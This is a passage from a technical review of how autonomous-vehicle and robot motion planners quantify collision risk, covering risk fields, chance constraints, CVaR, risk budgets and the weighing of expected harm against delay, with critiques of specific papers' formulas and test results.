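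The formula still gives the tailgating car a risk of zero because it uses the present closing speed, which is zero. Using the closing speed at impact, which would be at least 3.3 metres a second, would correct the error.

The formula also counts only the energy the ego vehicle absorbs. In the earlier example of a car hitting a pedestrian at 30 km/h, that is just 130 joules or so. Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not cover pedestrians and cyclists.

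The field was tested as a warning signal in 676 simulated cut-ins, in which a car 15 metres ahead moved into the ego vehicle's lane. The speeds of both cars varied, and 49 of the runs ended in a crash. The field flagged all 49, while a time to collision below 3 seconds flagged 25 and missed 24, all sideswipes. Neither measure gave a false alarm in the cut-ins. In 1,217 runs with a car braking hard ahead, both measures flagged every crash, but the field gave 85 false alarms and time to collision gave 98.

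The comparison somewhat favours the field because Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues set the standard deviation of the forward acceleration to 0.4 m/s² for the cut-ins and 2 m/s² for the hard braking, whereas on the road it is not known in advance which situation will happen. They warn that too large a value can cause false warnings in cut-ins and that too small a value can leave crashes undetected when a car brakes hard.

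The energy term can change how plans rank by risk. In another simulated test, a car's lane was about to end, and the field compared four plans over 4 seconds. A neighbouring vehicle could take any of 25 combinations of acceleration each second, giving 390,625 possible trajectories. The field gave the highest risk to changing lane while braking at 2 m/s², because a collision would be severe. A version of time to collision that ignores severity rated a lane change with gentler braking as the most dangerous. Both measures rated staying in the lane as the safest plan over those 4 seconds, even though the lane was about to end.

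The road edge has its own field, which fails the test because its collision probability does not come from a forecast of the car's movement. The field instead uses an exponential function of the distance to the barrier, scaled to equal 1 at the barrier and about 0.001 in the middle of the lane. Its harm term is a real energy.

### The driver's risk field

Most risk fields surround the obstacles. Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, put theirs around the driver. It represents the driver's belief about where the car might be in the next few seconds, allowing for errors of judgement and steering. The field follows the predicted path of the car. Its height at a distance s along the path is

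a = p × (s − v × t)²

where v is the speed, t is how many seconds ahead the driver looks, and p is a constant. The field gets wider with distance and when the driver turns the wheel. At the car itself, it is 2.25 times as high at 30 km/h as at 20. The program multiplies the field by a map of costs, such as a high cost for a tree, and adds up the result to get the perceived risk.

The simulated driver keeps to its preferred speed and slows or steers only when the perceived risk exceeds a threshold. Because it does not minimise risk, it can drift within its lane as people do. Kolekar and colleagues set the parameters using one 25-year-old man in a driving simulator, who drove a track 20 times, ten at his normal speed and ten faster. They compared the model with published studies of seven situations, including curves, narrow lanes and oncoming traffic, and its behaviour broadly followed the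 same trends as human drivers'. When a parked car stuck out into the lane, the model moved over and slowed down.

The model slowed because its widening field overlapped the parked car. The field accounted for the model's own possible steering errors, not for anyone hidden behind the car. On the example street, the model would therefore slow just as much beside an empty skip of the same size and cost. It also failed to return fully to its lane after overtaking, and it would speed up at a junction because there is more open road. Kolekar and colleagues suggest adding artificial costs for junctions and traffic lights.

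This field's probability is a driver's belief and its designers assign the harm, so it models how dangerous a situation feels. *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (He, Happee and Wang, 2023) compared it with people's reported feelings of risk in two datasets. The paper's own model, which measures how much a driver would have to change speed or direction to avoid a collision, generally matched the reports better but took longer to compute. A model of perceived risk may help make a ride feel safe, but people can feel safe in dangerous situations.

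### REACT

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *REACT*, base the height of their field on the kinetic energy of the other road user:

U = ½ × λ × m × v² × d × exp(−x² / a² − y² / b²)

Here m and v are the mass and speed of the other road user, and λ is a weight for its type, such as 1.5 for a truck and 0.8 for a pedestrian. The factor d is larger when the two road users are approaching each other. The distances x and y are measured along and across the other road user's direction of travel. The length a is 0.2 seconds times v, and b is 5 metres.

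The energy is a rough measure of harm, but the exponential depends on distance and is not a collision probability, so the field does not pass the test. A parked van and a child standing on the kerb have no kinetic energy, so neither produces any field. Before the factor d is applied, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second produces at most 63 joules, while a car at 30 km/h produces about 52,000. The formula therefore measures the threat that others pose to the car and leaves out almost all of the threat that the car poses to them. At 20 km/h, a is only 1.1 metres, so the field reaches further sideways than forwards, although Huang and colleagues meant to stretch it in the direction of travel.

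REACT averages the field over a grid around the car and compares the result with two thresholds, which start at 0.3 and 0.7 and shift with relative speed and braking. It advises the driver to slow down when the average exceeds the lower threshold and to take emergency action when it exceeds the upper one. It does not plan a trajectory. It is a reactive system by the definitions used here, although its full name includes the phrase "active collision-avoidance technique".

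Huang and colleagues first compared REACT with four other measures on highD, a set of recordings of German motorway traffic. The four were time to collision, time headway (the time a car takes to cover the gap to the one ahead), a safe-distance rule called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and Kolekar and colleagues' driver's risk field. In one example, a car cut in from the side. REACT and the driver's risk field gave warnings while it was moving across, and the other three only once it was in the lane. In another, the car ahead slowed down, and time headway and the safe-distance rule kept signalling danger after the danger had passed. These two examples do not give error rates for the whole data set.

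They then ran 16 trials with real vehicles at 15 to 25 km/h, half with REACT's voice warnings and half without. The trials covered a braking car ahead, a cut-in, a car approaching from behind and a conflict at a junction. REACT gave no false alarms and missed no dangers, while drivers without warnings had a false-alarm rate and a miss rate of 25% each. REACT responded within 35 to 50 milliseconds.

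| Situation | Unaided driver reacted after | REACT warned after |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | 2.7 s | 2.3 s |
| Car cuts in | 0.6 s | 1.7 s |
| Car approaches from behind | 0.8 s | 2.7 s |
| Conflict at a junction | 4.8 s | 4.4 s |

Response times are measured from the moment the other vehicle changed its behavior. REACT was 0.4 seconds faster than the driver in two situations and more than a second slower in the other two. According to Huang and colleagues, drivers reacted early to the car behind because they were responding when there was no real danger. The researchers also noticed that drivers with warnings tended to wait for the alert before acting.

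The perfect score is weak evidence, because a system that failed 31% of such trials would still have a 5% chance of passing all eight. The drivers also did the braking themselves, so the trials do not show how well a car would avoid collisions if REACT controlled it.

### A tuned field inside a planner

A field that fails the test can still prevent crashes. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (Janssen, Braat and colleagues, 2026) combines a neural network that normally drives the car with an MPC planner that takes over in unusual situations. The decision to switch and the planner's cost function use the same field, whose heights come from tables. A car has a height of 2, 3 or 4 depending on whether the rules classify it as low, medium or high risk, and a pedestrian has 2, 4 or 7. Entering a junction without right of way has a height of 4, the same as leaving the road.

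If the highest value along the network's path exceeds 0.7, the planner takes over. It plans up to 3 seconds ahead in steps of 0.15 seconds. The tests took place in the CARLA driving simulator, where a car or an ambulance ran a red light at one of four junctions. The simulator supplied some information, such as the exact speeds of other vehicles, that a real car would have to estimate.

| Crashes in 160 runs | Network alone | Network with field and MPC | Newer network alone |
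|---|---|---|---|
| Into another vehicle | 48 | 5 | 8 |
| Into trees or fences | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The system reduced collisions with other vehicles by 89%. Total crashes, including those into trees and fences, fell 75%, from 48 to 12. The newer network, which used no risk field, had only 8. All seven crashes into trees and fences happened at the same junction, when the planner steered away from the other vehicle and asked for a sharper turn than the car could make at that moment. This resembles the problem Koren and Borenstein described, in which the vehicle cannot follow the field's commands quickly enough. The system also ran slower than real time, so it could not yet drive a real car.

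Unlike probabilities, tables of field heights can represent rules. A car should give way to an ambulance even when a collision is unlikely, and a designer can make it do so by raising the field across the junction. Distance penalties can also carry useful information. In *STRAP*, Ning, Bian and colleagues (2025) gave a traffic predictor two extra inputs, one based only on the distance between vehicles and the other on how close they would come and when. Its average error was 4.8% lower than that of the best existing methods on one motorway dataset and 31.2% lower on another.

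However, nobody can check a tuned height against crash records. If a planner instead estimates a collision probability of one in a million, engineers can in principle count how often such collisions happen and correct the estimate. Janssen and colleagues chose their threshold of 0.7 by experiment, and it corresponds to no particular chance of a crash. A different car, junction or set of table values could need a different threshold, and only further testing would reveal this.

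## Limiting collision probability with constraints

A planner that only adds risk to its cost will accept almost any risk if the saving in time is large enough. A chance constraint prevents this. It is a rule that the collision probability of a plan must stay below a set limit δ:

P(collision) ≤ δ

The planner discards every plan whose collision probability exceeds a limit δ, then picks the remaining plan that minimizes its objective function. δ is a probability that engineers can in principle check, unlike the height of a tuned potential field.

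### From a limit to a safety margin

For a Gaussian forecast, the rule reduces to keeping a minimum distance. In the earlier overtaking example, the cyclist's sideways position had a standard deviation σ of 0.4 metres, and the collision probability at a planned gap d was Φ(−d / σ). This stays within the limit as long as

d ≥ z × σ

where z is the number of standard deviations that a bell curve exceeds with probability δ. For limits of 5%, 0.1% and one in a million, z is 1.64, 3.09 and 4.75, so the car needs margins of 0.66, 1.24 and 1.90 metres. The program looks up z once, and after that the planner only has to compare distances.

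In this example, tightening the limit from 0.1% to one in a million adds only 66 centimetres to the margin. But the margin also grows with the standard deviation σ, which increases as forecasts extend further ahead. If σ reaches 1.2 metres four seconds ahead, the one-in-a-million margin is 5.7 metres, which is wider than a traffic lane.

*Fast Stochastic Post-Fault Replanning for Launch Vehicles under Persistent Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) applies the same conversion to rockets that must replan their ascent after a fault. Several uncertain quantities affect each constraint, so the program uses a linear approximation of the constraint near the planned trajectory and combines the uncertainties into one standard deviation.

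### Sharing a risk budget among time steps

The margin above limits the collision probability at a single time step. If a planner allows 5% at each of 20 steps, the collision probability of the whole plan could reach 100% in the worst case. To limit the total, the planner can divide the allowed probability among the steps. The total is at most the sum of the per-step probabilities, so a plan that keeps every step within its share also stays within the overall limit.

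Dividing the allowed collision probability equally among time steps can waste most of it. With a total of 1% over 20 steps, each step gets 0.05%, and the car must stay 1.32 metres from the cyclist. If the car is beside the cyclist for only two steps, the other 18 shares go unused. Giving those two steps 0.5% each keeps the total at 1% and reduces the required distance to 1.03 metres.

Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams introduced this idea, called risk allocation, in 2008. Their method starts from a plan that keeps every step within its share of the allowed collision probability, then moves unused allowance to the steps that are at their limit. Dai, Schaffert and colleagues adapted it for robot arms, where finding a first acceptable plan is hard, in *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018). Their program begins with equal shares, plans a path without considering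 uncertainty, and estimates the collision probability at each point. Where a point exceeds its share, the program gives it some of the allowance that other points are not using, requires the arm to stay further from obstacles there, and plans again.

### Limiting the worst outcomes

A chance constraint treats a scrape and a fatal crash alike. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, takes severity into account by averaging the losses in the worst stated fraction of outcomes. The usual formula is

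CVaR = the minimum over c of [c + E(max(L − c, 0)) / α]

where L is the loss, E means the average over all outcomes, and α is the fraction, such as 5%. The value of c that gives the minimum is the loss at the edge of the worst fraction.

Suppose a warehouse robot's route has a 90% chance of no damage, a 7% chance of a scrape costing $100 and a 3% chance of a crash costing $1,000. The CVaR here is the average cost of the worst 5% of outcomes, which consists of the crashes and 2 percentage points of scrapes. It is therefore (3 × 1,000 + 2 × 100) / 5, or $640. A second route has a 10% chance of a scrape and no chance of a crash. Both routes have a 10% collision probability, but the second route's CVaR is only $100.

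A planner can limit CVaR as well as collision probability. *Risk-Averse Receding Horizon Motion Planning for Obstacle Avoidance using Coherent Risk Measures* (2022) does this for a family of measures that includes CVaR. The planner computes the margins that depend only on errors in the robot's own motion in advance, since they stay the same, and recomputes the obstacle margins as the robot moves because they change with distance.

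*RADIUS* (Liu, Adu and colleagues, 2023) notes that CVaR is difficult to calculate exactly and that planners often estimate it from samples. This works poorly for rare events because the worst 0.1% of 1,000 samples is a single sample.

### RADIUS

Liu and colleagues' planner limits collision probability and does most of its geometric calculations before the car sets off. It chooses among four kinds of manoeuvre: changing speed, changing direction, changing lane and turning left. A target speed and a sideways displacement fix the details of each manoeuvre. For every short interval of a manoeuvre, a program computes in advance a polygon, called a reachable set, that contains every place the car's body could be, allowing for errors in the model of the car. Every plan ends with braking to a standstill.

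On the road, the planner enlarges each polygon by the size of the other vehicle and covers it with small triangles. Over each triangle, it replaces the forecast with a simple curved surface that is never below the forecast, because it can calculate the probability under such a surface with a formula. It then adds up these probabilities for all triangles, intervals and vehicles. If the forecast is right, the sum is at least as high as the true collision probability. The sum also accounts for collisions between time steps because it covers whole intervals. The planner searches for the pair of numbers that minimizes its objective while keeping this sum below the limit.

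In 9,000 random test cases, the bound was too high by an average of about 0.7 percentage points, compared with estimates from a million random samples per case. Cantelli's inequality, a standard formula that holds for any distribution with a given mean and standard deviation, was about 18 points too high for Gaussian forecasts.

Liu and colleagues then simulated 10,000 drives of 1,000 metres in dense motorway traffic, with a 5% limit on collision probability. They compared RADIUS with two other planners that limit collision probability and with REFINE, which treats everything within five standard deviations of a vehicle's forecast position as occupied.

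| Planner | Finished | Stopped safely | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIUS | 80.3% | 18.9% | 0.8% |
| CCPBA | 44.5% | 55.1% | 0.4% |
| Planner using Cantelli's inequality | 25.6% | 0% | 74.4% |
| REFINE | 61.0% | 39.0% | 0% |

A tighter bound let the car travel further. The planner with the most cautious formula crashed often for other reasons, mainly that it has no braking plan to fall back on.

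To see the effect of the limit, Liu and colleagues had the car turn left across oncoming traffic, with 1,000 runs at each setting.

| Limit per plan | Runs that crashed | Average time to finish the turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 8.9 s |
| 5% | 0.1% | 8.8 s |
| 10% | 0.5% | 8.2 s |
| 20% | 1.3% | 6.1 s |
| 50% | 4.4% | 5.9 s |

A higher limit makes the car quicker but more dangerous. The crash rate was at most a tenth of the limit in every row, so a designer aiming for crashes in 1% of turns would have to set the limit close to 20%. Raising the limit from 10% to 20% saved about 2 seconds, while raising it from 20% to 50% saved only 0.2 seconds and more than tripled the crashes.

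### Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI

*Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (Trevisan, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) adds a limit on collision probability to MPPI, which averages many random control sequences. The planner tries 400 sequences per cycle, each with 20 steps of 0.2 seconds. It must therefore compute 8,000 collision probabilities per cycle, each covering all nearby pedestrians.

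To compute collision probabilities quickly, the program reuses its random samples. At each time step, it draws 20,000 points from a rectangle that contains all 400 candidate positions of the robot and looks up the forecast at each point once. It then estimates each candidate's collision probability from the points that fall inside a circle around that position. A planning cycle took about 0.1 seconds on a laptop with a graphics processor, and the robot replanned every 0.2 seconds.

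The planner penalizes every sequence in proportion to its collision probability. It adds a large penalty for each step with a collision probability above 5%, which leaves the sequence with almost no weight in the average.

In simulations, a robot drove along a corridor 6 metres wide with a target speed of 2 metres a second. With 12 pedestrians, it finished without a collision in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 43 for ordinary MPPI, which plans around a single predicted path for each person. The safer planner took 19.9 seconds and ordinary MPPI took 19.0. A planner using model predictive control with a 5% limit was collision-free in 96 runs but took 21.3 seconds. In a 65-second trial with a real robot and five people, there were no collisions, and the collision probability averaged 2.3% and peaked at 5.4%.

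The peak exceeded the limit because the limit applies to the sampled sequences, not to the plan averaged from them. If a person is straight ahead, half of the good sequences may pass on the left and half on the right, and their average goes through the person. Trevisan and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the robot carrying out only the first step of each plan before it plans again.

The published formula also has a flaw when people are close together. Each pedestrian's forecast at a point is a density, in probability per square metre, and can exceed 1, but the formula combines the forecasts as if they were probabilities. If two people's forecasts both have a density of 2 at some point, the formula gives 1 − (1 − 2) × (1 − 2) = 0, as if nobody could be there. Adding the densities would avoid the problem.

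In *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) got much worse results from the same method in a longer corridor where the robot also had to estimate its own position. In the densest of three crowds, the method reached the goal in 50% of runs, against 48% for ordinary MPPI and 78% for their own planner, which accounts for the robot's position error. Their horizon was 2 seconds instead of 4, which gives the robot less time to react. They also define their threshold of 0.95 in two ways, as the required chance of avoiding a collision and as the collision probability above which the planner rejects a sequence. If the program used the second definition, the planner rejected almost nothing, and the test is weak evidence of how well a 5% limit works.

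### A tight limit for lorries

In *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control*, Börve, Murgovski and Laine (2025) study lorries with trailers that must negotiate with another driver. In their model, the other driver repeatedly chooses between braking and continuing, so the possible futures form a tree. The planner is given the probability of each branch and must limit the total probability of the futures in which the vehicles come too close.

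This total is hard to optimise because it changes in jumps, which give an optimiser no slope to follow. A future counts in full if the gap is slightly too small and not at all if it is just large enough. A common remedy replaces the jump with a smooth curve that never falls below it, but this overstates the danger of near misses. With the settings in Börve and colleagues' comparison, a gap of 0.93 metres counts as 36% of a violation although only 0.6 metres is required.

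Their alternative gives every future its own share e of the limit and requires

λ₁ × g + λ₂ × (p − e) < 0

where p is the probability of that future, g is positive when the vehicles are too close, and the optimiser can choose any positive λ₁ and λ₂. The sum can only be negative if at least one of its parts is. So either the gap is large enough or the share covers the whole probability of that future. The condition is smooth, but it permits exactly what the original rule permits.

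In the main test, a self-driving lorry and a human-driven one approached an unregulated crossing at 20 km/h, each 15 metres away. The planner computed one plan for the next 4.9 seconds without replanning, and Börve and colleagues sampled 10,000 possible behaviours of the human driver. All the limits were 5%.

| Planner | Crossed first | Came too close | Steps too close, average per run |
|---|---|---|---|
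| Avoids every possible future | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Limit on each step, smooth curve | 46.2% | 3.7% | 0.11 |
| Limit on each step, tight | 50.0% | 4.9% | 0.16 |
| Limit on whole plan, smooth curve | 47.1% | 0% | 0.00003 |
| Limit on whole plan, tight | 47.6% | 1.7% | 0.05 |

The tight versions used nearly all of their allowance. The limit on the whole plan applies to the sum of the probabilities at each step, and that sum reached 5%. However, only 1.7% of runs came too close, because those runs stayed too close for about three steps each, so the sum counted each one about three times.

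Another version applied the 5% limit separately at each branch point of the tree and never crossed first. Each of the driver's choices was far more likely than 5% at the start, so the planner had to be safe against both.

In a second test, the lorry had to change lane in slow traffic while replanning, using a driver model learned from data. None of the planners had a collision in 100 runs. The tight versions completed the lane change in 77 to 81 runs, compared with 69 for the planner that avoids collisions in every possible future, a modest difference for so few runs. Börve and colleagues note that the guarantee no longer holds when the probabilities come from a learned model.

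### Why bounds are often too cautious

Much of the caution comes from using formulas that must also hold in cases worse than the real one. The cyclist example shows how much this can increase the margin. The margins in the middle column below are calculated by requiring the average gap in the worst outcomes to be positive, which is stricter than the chance constraint. The last column uses Cantelli's inequality, which gives a margin of σ × √((1 − δ) / δ).

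| Limit | Gaussian forecast | CVaR, Gaussian forecast | Any forecast with the same standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.66 m | 0.83 m | 1.74 m |
| 0.1% | 1.24 m | 1.35 m | 12.6 m |
| One in a million | 1.90 m | 1.98 m | 400 m |

Leaving 400 metres beside a cyclist is impractical, but 1.90 metres is correct only if the forecast still follows a normal distribution more than four standard deviations from its centre, where there is rarely any data to check it.

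Planners add further caution when they enlarge vehicles to simple shapes, sum the risks of overlapping events, or plan as if they would learn nothing on the way. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, compare planning without expecting to learn anything to moving among other vehicles with closed eyes. They simulated a vehicle that had to pass another at a T-junction in a trailer yard within 25 seconds, with a collision limit of 1%. A planner that expected to learn nothing, but replanned every second, collided in 0.1% of 1,000 runs. A planner that optimistically assumed it would keep observing the other vehicle and receive the most likely observations was faster, but it collided in 1.5% of runs, which exceeded the limit.

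### When no plan satisfies the limit

A planner with a strict limit on collision probability may find that every plan exceeds it, for example when a car cuts in closely, but the planner must still act. In that case, RADIUS carries out the braking part of its previous plan, whose collision probability it has already checked. The planner that used Cantelli's inequality maintained its speed while it kept searching for a plan, and it sometimes hit the vehicle in front.

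Other planners relax the rule. In Trevisan and colleagues' comparison, when the planner based on model predictive control found no plan within the limit, it tried again with a penalty for exceeding the limit, and braked if that also failed. Their own planner needs no special procedure, because its average favours the sequences with the fewest steps above 5% even if all 400 are penalised. The average also includes one sequence with zero speed throughout, so braking is always an option.

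Whether stopping is safe depends on where the car stops. Liu and colleagues count a stationary car as safe because any collision would then be someone else's fault. By this definition, the 19% of RADIUS drives that ended at a standstill in dense motorway traffic were safe, although stopping there might endanger the drivers behind.

### Choosing the limit

One natural choice is to allow the planner as many collisions as a human driver has. The conversion is

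δ = (speed × horizon) / (average distance between crashes)

American police records contain roughly one crash per 500,000 miles driven. A car at 25 mph covers 0.014 miles in 2 seconds, so if the limit is set to match this rate, it is about 3 in 100 million for a 2-second horizon and about 1 in 9 million for an 8-second horizon. The crash rate is uncertain because many minor crashes are not reported to the police, and it varies with the type of road.

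Huang and colleagues made a similar calculation for trailer yards. They limited the collision probability to one in a million for each 25-second task, which they describe as about one collision per year of operation, similar to the rate for human drivers there. The yearly figure holds if the truck drives day and night.

The limits in most planning research are far higher. The next table shows how often a vehicle would collide if its collision probability were always at the limit.

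| Limit | Average time between collisions |
|---|---|
| Human driver, one crash per 500,000 miles at 25 mph | 20,000 hours |
| Huang and colleagues' trailer yard, one in a million per 25 s | 6,900 hours |
| Huang and colleagues' T-junction, 1% per 25 s | 42 minutes |
| RADIUS, 5% per plan, with a new plan every 3 s | 1 minute |
| Trevisan and colleagues, 5% per 0.2 s step | 4 seconds |

Both planners with 5% limits had far fewer collisions than the limits allowed. Trevisan and colleagues' robot had collisions in 2% of its 20-second runs, or about one every 17 minutes, whereas its limit would have allowed one every 4 seconds. A 5% limit in such a planner is therefore a tuning setting, much like the 0.7 threshold on Janssen and colleagues' risk field. Adjusting it makes the robot more or less cautious, but it is not an estimate of how often the robot will hit someone.

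Huang and colleagues chose a high limit of 1% for the T-junction so that they could count collisions in a reasonable number of runs. When they lowered the limit to one in a million for a harder left turn, 1,000 runs produced no collisions, a result that would be likely even if the planner had exceeded the limit.

Forecast error is another reason to set a loose limit. *CoSel* (2026), a method for choosing among a driving system's candidate manoeuvres, allows predicted collision probabilities up to a level that corresponds to an observed probability of about 20%. Its predictor is off by 0.5 metres on average over the first 2 seconds and by 2 metres at 4 seconds, which is more than half a lane. Near a junction, the forecasts of other cars cover so much of the road that a stricter limit would reject most plans in which the car moves. The method checks the chosen manoeuvre again at the next decision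 step, when the forecast is better.

Applying the human average to every horizon would not work either, because human drivers take most of their risk in a few places. On the quiet street with the van, the earlier estimate was a 1 in 8 million chance of meeting someone the car could not avoid at 30 km/h. The human-equivalent limit for 8 seconds at that speed is about 1 in 12 million. The chance falls in proportion to speed, so the car would have to slow to about 20 km/h, which seems sensible. On the busy shopping street, the chance was 1 in 11,500, roughly a thousand times the limit, so the car would have to pass the van at about 30 metres an hour.

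The second result depends partly on the assumption that one pedestrian in a hundred steps out without looking, which is probably too pessimistic. If the estimate were right, a driver who passed ten such vans a day would hit somebody about every three years, and real drivers do much better than that. Even with a better estimate, some places would be much riskier than the average, and a planner that holds each of them to the average may freeze where a careful driver would go slowly.

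### Replanning renews the budget

Limiting the collision probability of each plan does not limit the risk of a whole journey, because the limit starts over every time the planner makes a new plan. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a racetrack that has two sharp bends. Taking the first at 100 mph gives a 10% chance of a crash, and so does taking the second at 90 mph. Both are safe at 70 mph. The goal is to keep the total crash probability at or below 10%.

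With both bends ahead, the planner plans to use the whole 10% on the first and take the second slowly. If the car gets through the first bend, the planner replans with only the second bend ahead and a new 10% allowance, so it takes that one fast too. The total crash probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%, even though every plan met the 10% limit.

The excess can be much larger on a longer trip. Suppose a designer wants a collision probability of at most 1% over 200 steps and so allows each 20-step plan 0.1%. In the worst case, the planner puts the whole 0.1% on the first step of every plan, and the total comes to 20%. In general, the total can exceed the intended limit by a factor equal to the number of steps in the horizon.

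Liu and colleagues state that their planner, RADIUS, keeps the collision probability below its limit "for all time", but their proof applies the limit to each plan separately, so the total probability over many plans can exceed it. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) likewise notes that limiting risk at each predicted moment does not guarantee the same limit over the path the system actually follows.

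In practice, replanning often lowers the risk, as in Althoff's forked corridor, because the car will have seen more by the time it reaches the later part of the plan. This helps explain why planners can renew a 5% allowance many times a minute and still rarely crash. But nobody can calculate a trip's crash rate from the limit alone, because renewing the allowance raises the rate and replanning with new information lowers it, both by unknown amounts.

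### Limits for a whole trip

Huang and colleagues' solution is a planner that starts with a risk budget for the task and subtracts the collision probability of each step as it takes it, whether or not a collision occurs. On the racetrack, the car would have used its whole budget by the end of the first bend and would take the second at 70 mph. At each step, the planner also reserves enough of the budget for an emergency stop, and it stops if no plan fits the remaining budget. Designers can also let the budget grow by a fixed amount per step, which suits driving with no fixed end.

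At the T-junction, this planner collided in 1.0% of runs, matching the limit. Its penalty for time and discomfort was slightly lower than that of the planner that collided in 0.1% of runs, and 9.6% lower with the one-in-a-million limit. Huang and colleagues also ran it on a real truck that avoided virtual vehicles, and it stayed within its risk budget.

The truck's budget shows how much the units matter. It started at 1 in 100,000 and grew by one in a million at every step. If the steps were the truck's planning cycles, 20 a second, the budget would grow by about 7 percentage points an hour, enough to allow a collision every 14 hours of driving. If the steps were one second long, it would allow one every 280 hours.

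A fixed budget has the opposite problem. If the truck uses it up halfway through the task, it has to stand still, since any movement carries some risk. The guarantee also depends on accurate collision probabilities, and Huang and colleagues assume that somebody has checked the forecasting models separately.

Other researchers try to limit the collision probability of the whole trip directly, which they call a mission-wide constraint. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (2021) studied how a replanning controller could satisfy such a constraint. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) still reported that no known replanning scheme rigorously guaranteed this. *Probabilistically safe controllers based on control barrier functions* (2024) gives a weaker guarantee. It limits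 the probability of leaving the safe region at the next step, and from this derives a limit on the average number of violations over a whole run.

*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) limits the risk of an entire finite trajectory by dynamic programming, the method of working backwards that produced the ACAS X tables. Schmid and colleagues also found a fault in the usual approach, which minimises the average cost over all outcomes, including crashes. A drone that crashes halfway uses only half the battery power, so with a 5% limit on crashes, a planner could lower its average battery use by about 2.5% by crashing as often as the limit allows. They avoid this by averaging the cost over safe outcomes only. They tested their method on a simulated vehicle moving among obstacles on a flat surface, which is a much simpler problem than driving across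 a city.

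## Weighing risk against progress and between people

A limit on collision probability rules out some plans, but it treats a plan just inside the limit the same as one far inside it. A risk-weighted planner gives these two plans different costs, because it counts risk alongside everything else:

total cost = delay + discomfort + w × expected harm

The risk weight w sets the most delay or discomfort the planner will add to remove one unit of expected harm. If delay is measured in seconds and a death has a harm of 1, w is the number of seconds of delay that count as much as one death. Discomfort must also be converted to seconds, so designers might, for example, count a spell of firm braking as one second of delay.

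### Two ways past a cyclist

A car with one passenger catches up with a cyclist on a narrow road. It can overtake at once and leave a small gap, or brake and follow until the road widens, which takes 6 seconds longer. Suppose a collision would have a 10% chance of killing the cyclist, and the other figures are as follows.

| Plan | Delay | Discomfort | Collision probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
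| Overtake now | 0 s | 0 s | 1 in 10 million | 10 per billion passes |
| Wait | 6 s | 1 s | 1 in 100 million | 1 per billion passes |

Waiting adds 7 seconds to the cost and prevents 9 deaths per billion passes. It has the lower total cost if w is above 7 / 0.000000009 seconds per death, or about 216,000 hours per death.

| Risk weight, per death | Cost of overtaking now | Cost of waiting | Choice |
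|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 hours | 3.6 s | 7.4 s | Overtake |
| 216,000 hours | 7.8 s | 7.8 s | Tie |
| 707,000 hours | 25.4 s | 9.5 s | Wait |

The highest of these weights comes from two values that the US Department of Transportation recommended in 2015. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, quotes them as $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of one person's time. At these values, preventing one death is worth about 707,000 hours, or 81 years, of one person's time.

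These values would make a car very cautious on the example street. In an earlier calculation, hitting a pedestrian at 23 km/h counted as 10 or 100 hours of delay. Under the official values, with a 3.9% chance of death at that speed, it counts as 27,600 hours. Slowing from 30 to 20 km/h past the van is then worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 83 million chance of preventing such an impact. Even on the quiet street, the chance was about 1 in 24 million, a third of the 1 in 8 million chance of meeting somebody the car could not avoid.

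The number of passengers also affects the planner's decision, although it doesn't change the danger to the cyclist. With four people in the car, waiting behind the cyclist takes up 28 seconds of their combined time, and at 707,000 hours per death the planner overtakes. An empty robotaxi, like the one in Santa Monica, delays no passengers, so there is little reason for it to overtake unless its designers also count the delay to drivers behind it or the company's lost earnings.

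### Weights and limits

A risk-weighted planner can always choose the best-scoring of the available plans, whereas a hard limit can rule them all out. Goodall makes the same point about fixed rules, which can conflict and leave a car no option but to stop, often a dangerous choice on a fast road. A rule that puts avoiding other vehicles above everything except avoiding pedestrians and cyclists could also make a car speed up for a 1% chance of escaping a crash, when braking would have made the crash much milder.

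Without a limit on the chance of a collision, though, a planner that treats one death as equal to 707,000 hours of delay overtakes the cyclist whenever waiting would take more than 23 seconds. To save an hour, it would accept a 1 in 70,000 chance of hitting the cyclist. A limit of 1 in 20 million would forbid the narrow pass however long the wait.

The trade-off depends on numbers whose implications can be easy to miss in a table. Goodall reproduces a table from a Google patent, in which a car stuck behind a lorry considers changing lanes to see the traffic light. The program multiplies the magnitude of each bad event by the event's probability. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and interfering with a planned right turn has a magnitude of 50, so interfering with the turn is as bad as a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian. By the official values, delaying one passenger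 by a minute is as bad as a 1 in 42 million chance of a death. Goodall notes that the patent's magnitudes are only examples.

A planner can also combine a maximum acceptable risk with a weighing of risk against progress. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) describe a planner that sorts candidate trajectories into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision if everyone moves as predicted, above the maximum acceptable risk, and valid. The planner chooses only from the best level that contains any trajectories. If some are valid, it weighs risk against comfort and progress. If none are, it ignores comfort and progress and picks the trajectory with the lowest risk cost. In their example, a car stays behind cyclists because overtaking would exceed the maximum risk and following would not. They leave the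 choice of maximum to public debate.

### Whose harm counts

Two plans with the same total expected harm can put the danger on different people. Goodall describes another patent, in which a car between a large lorry and a small car moves away from the lorry because hitting the small car would do less damage. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes and lorry drivers slightly fewer, without anyone having consulted either group.

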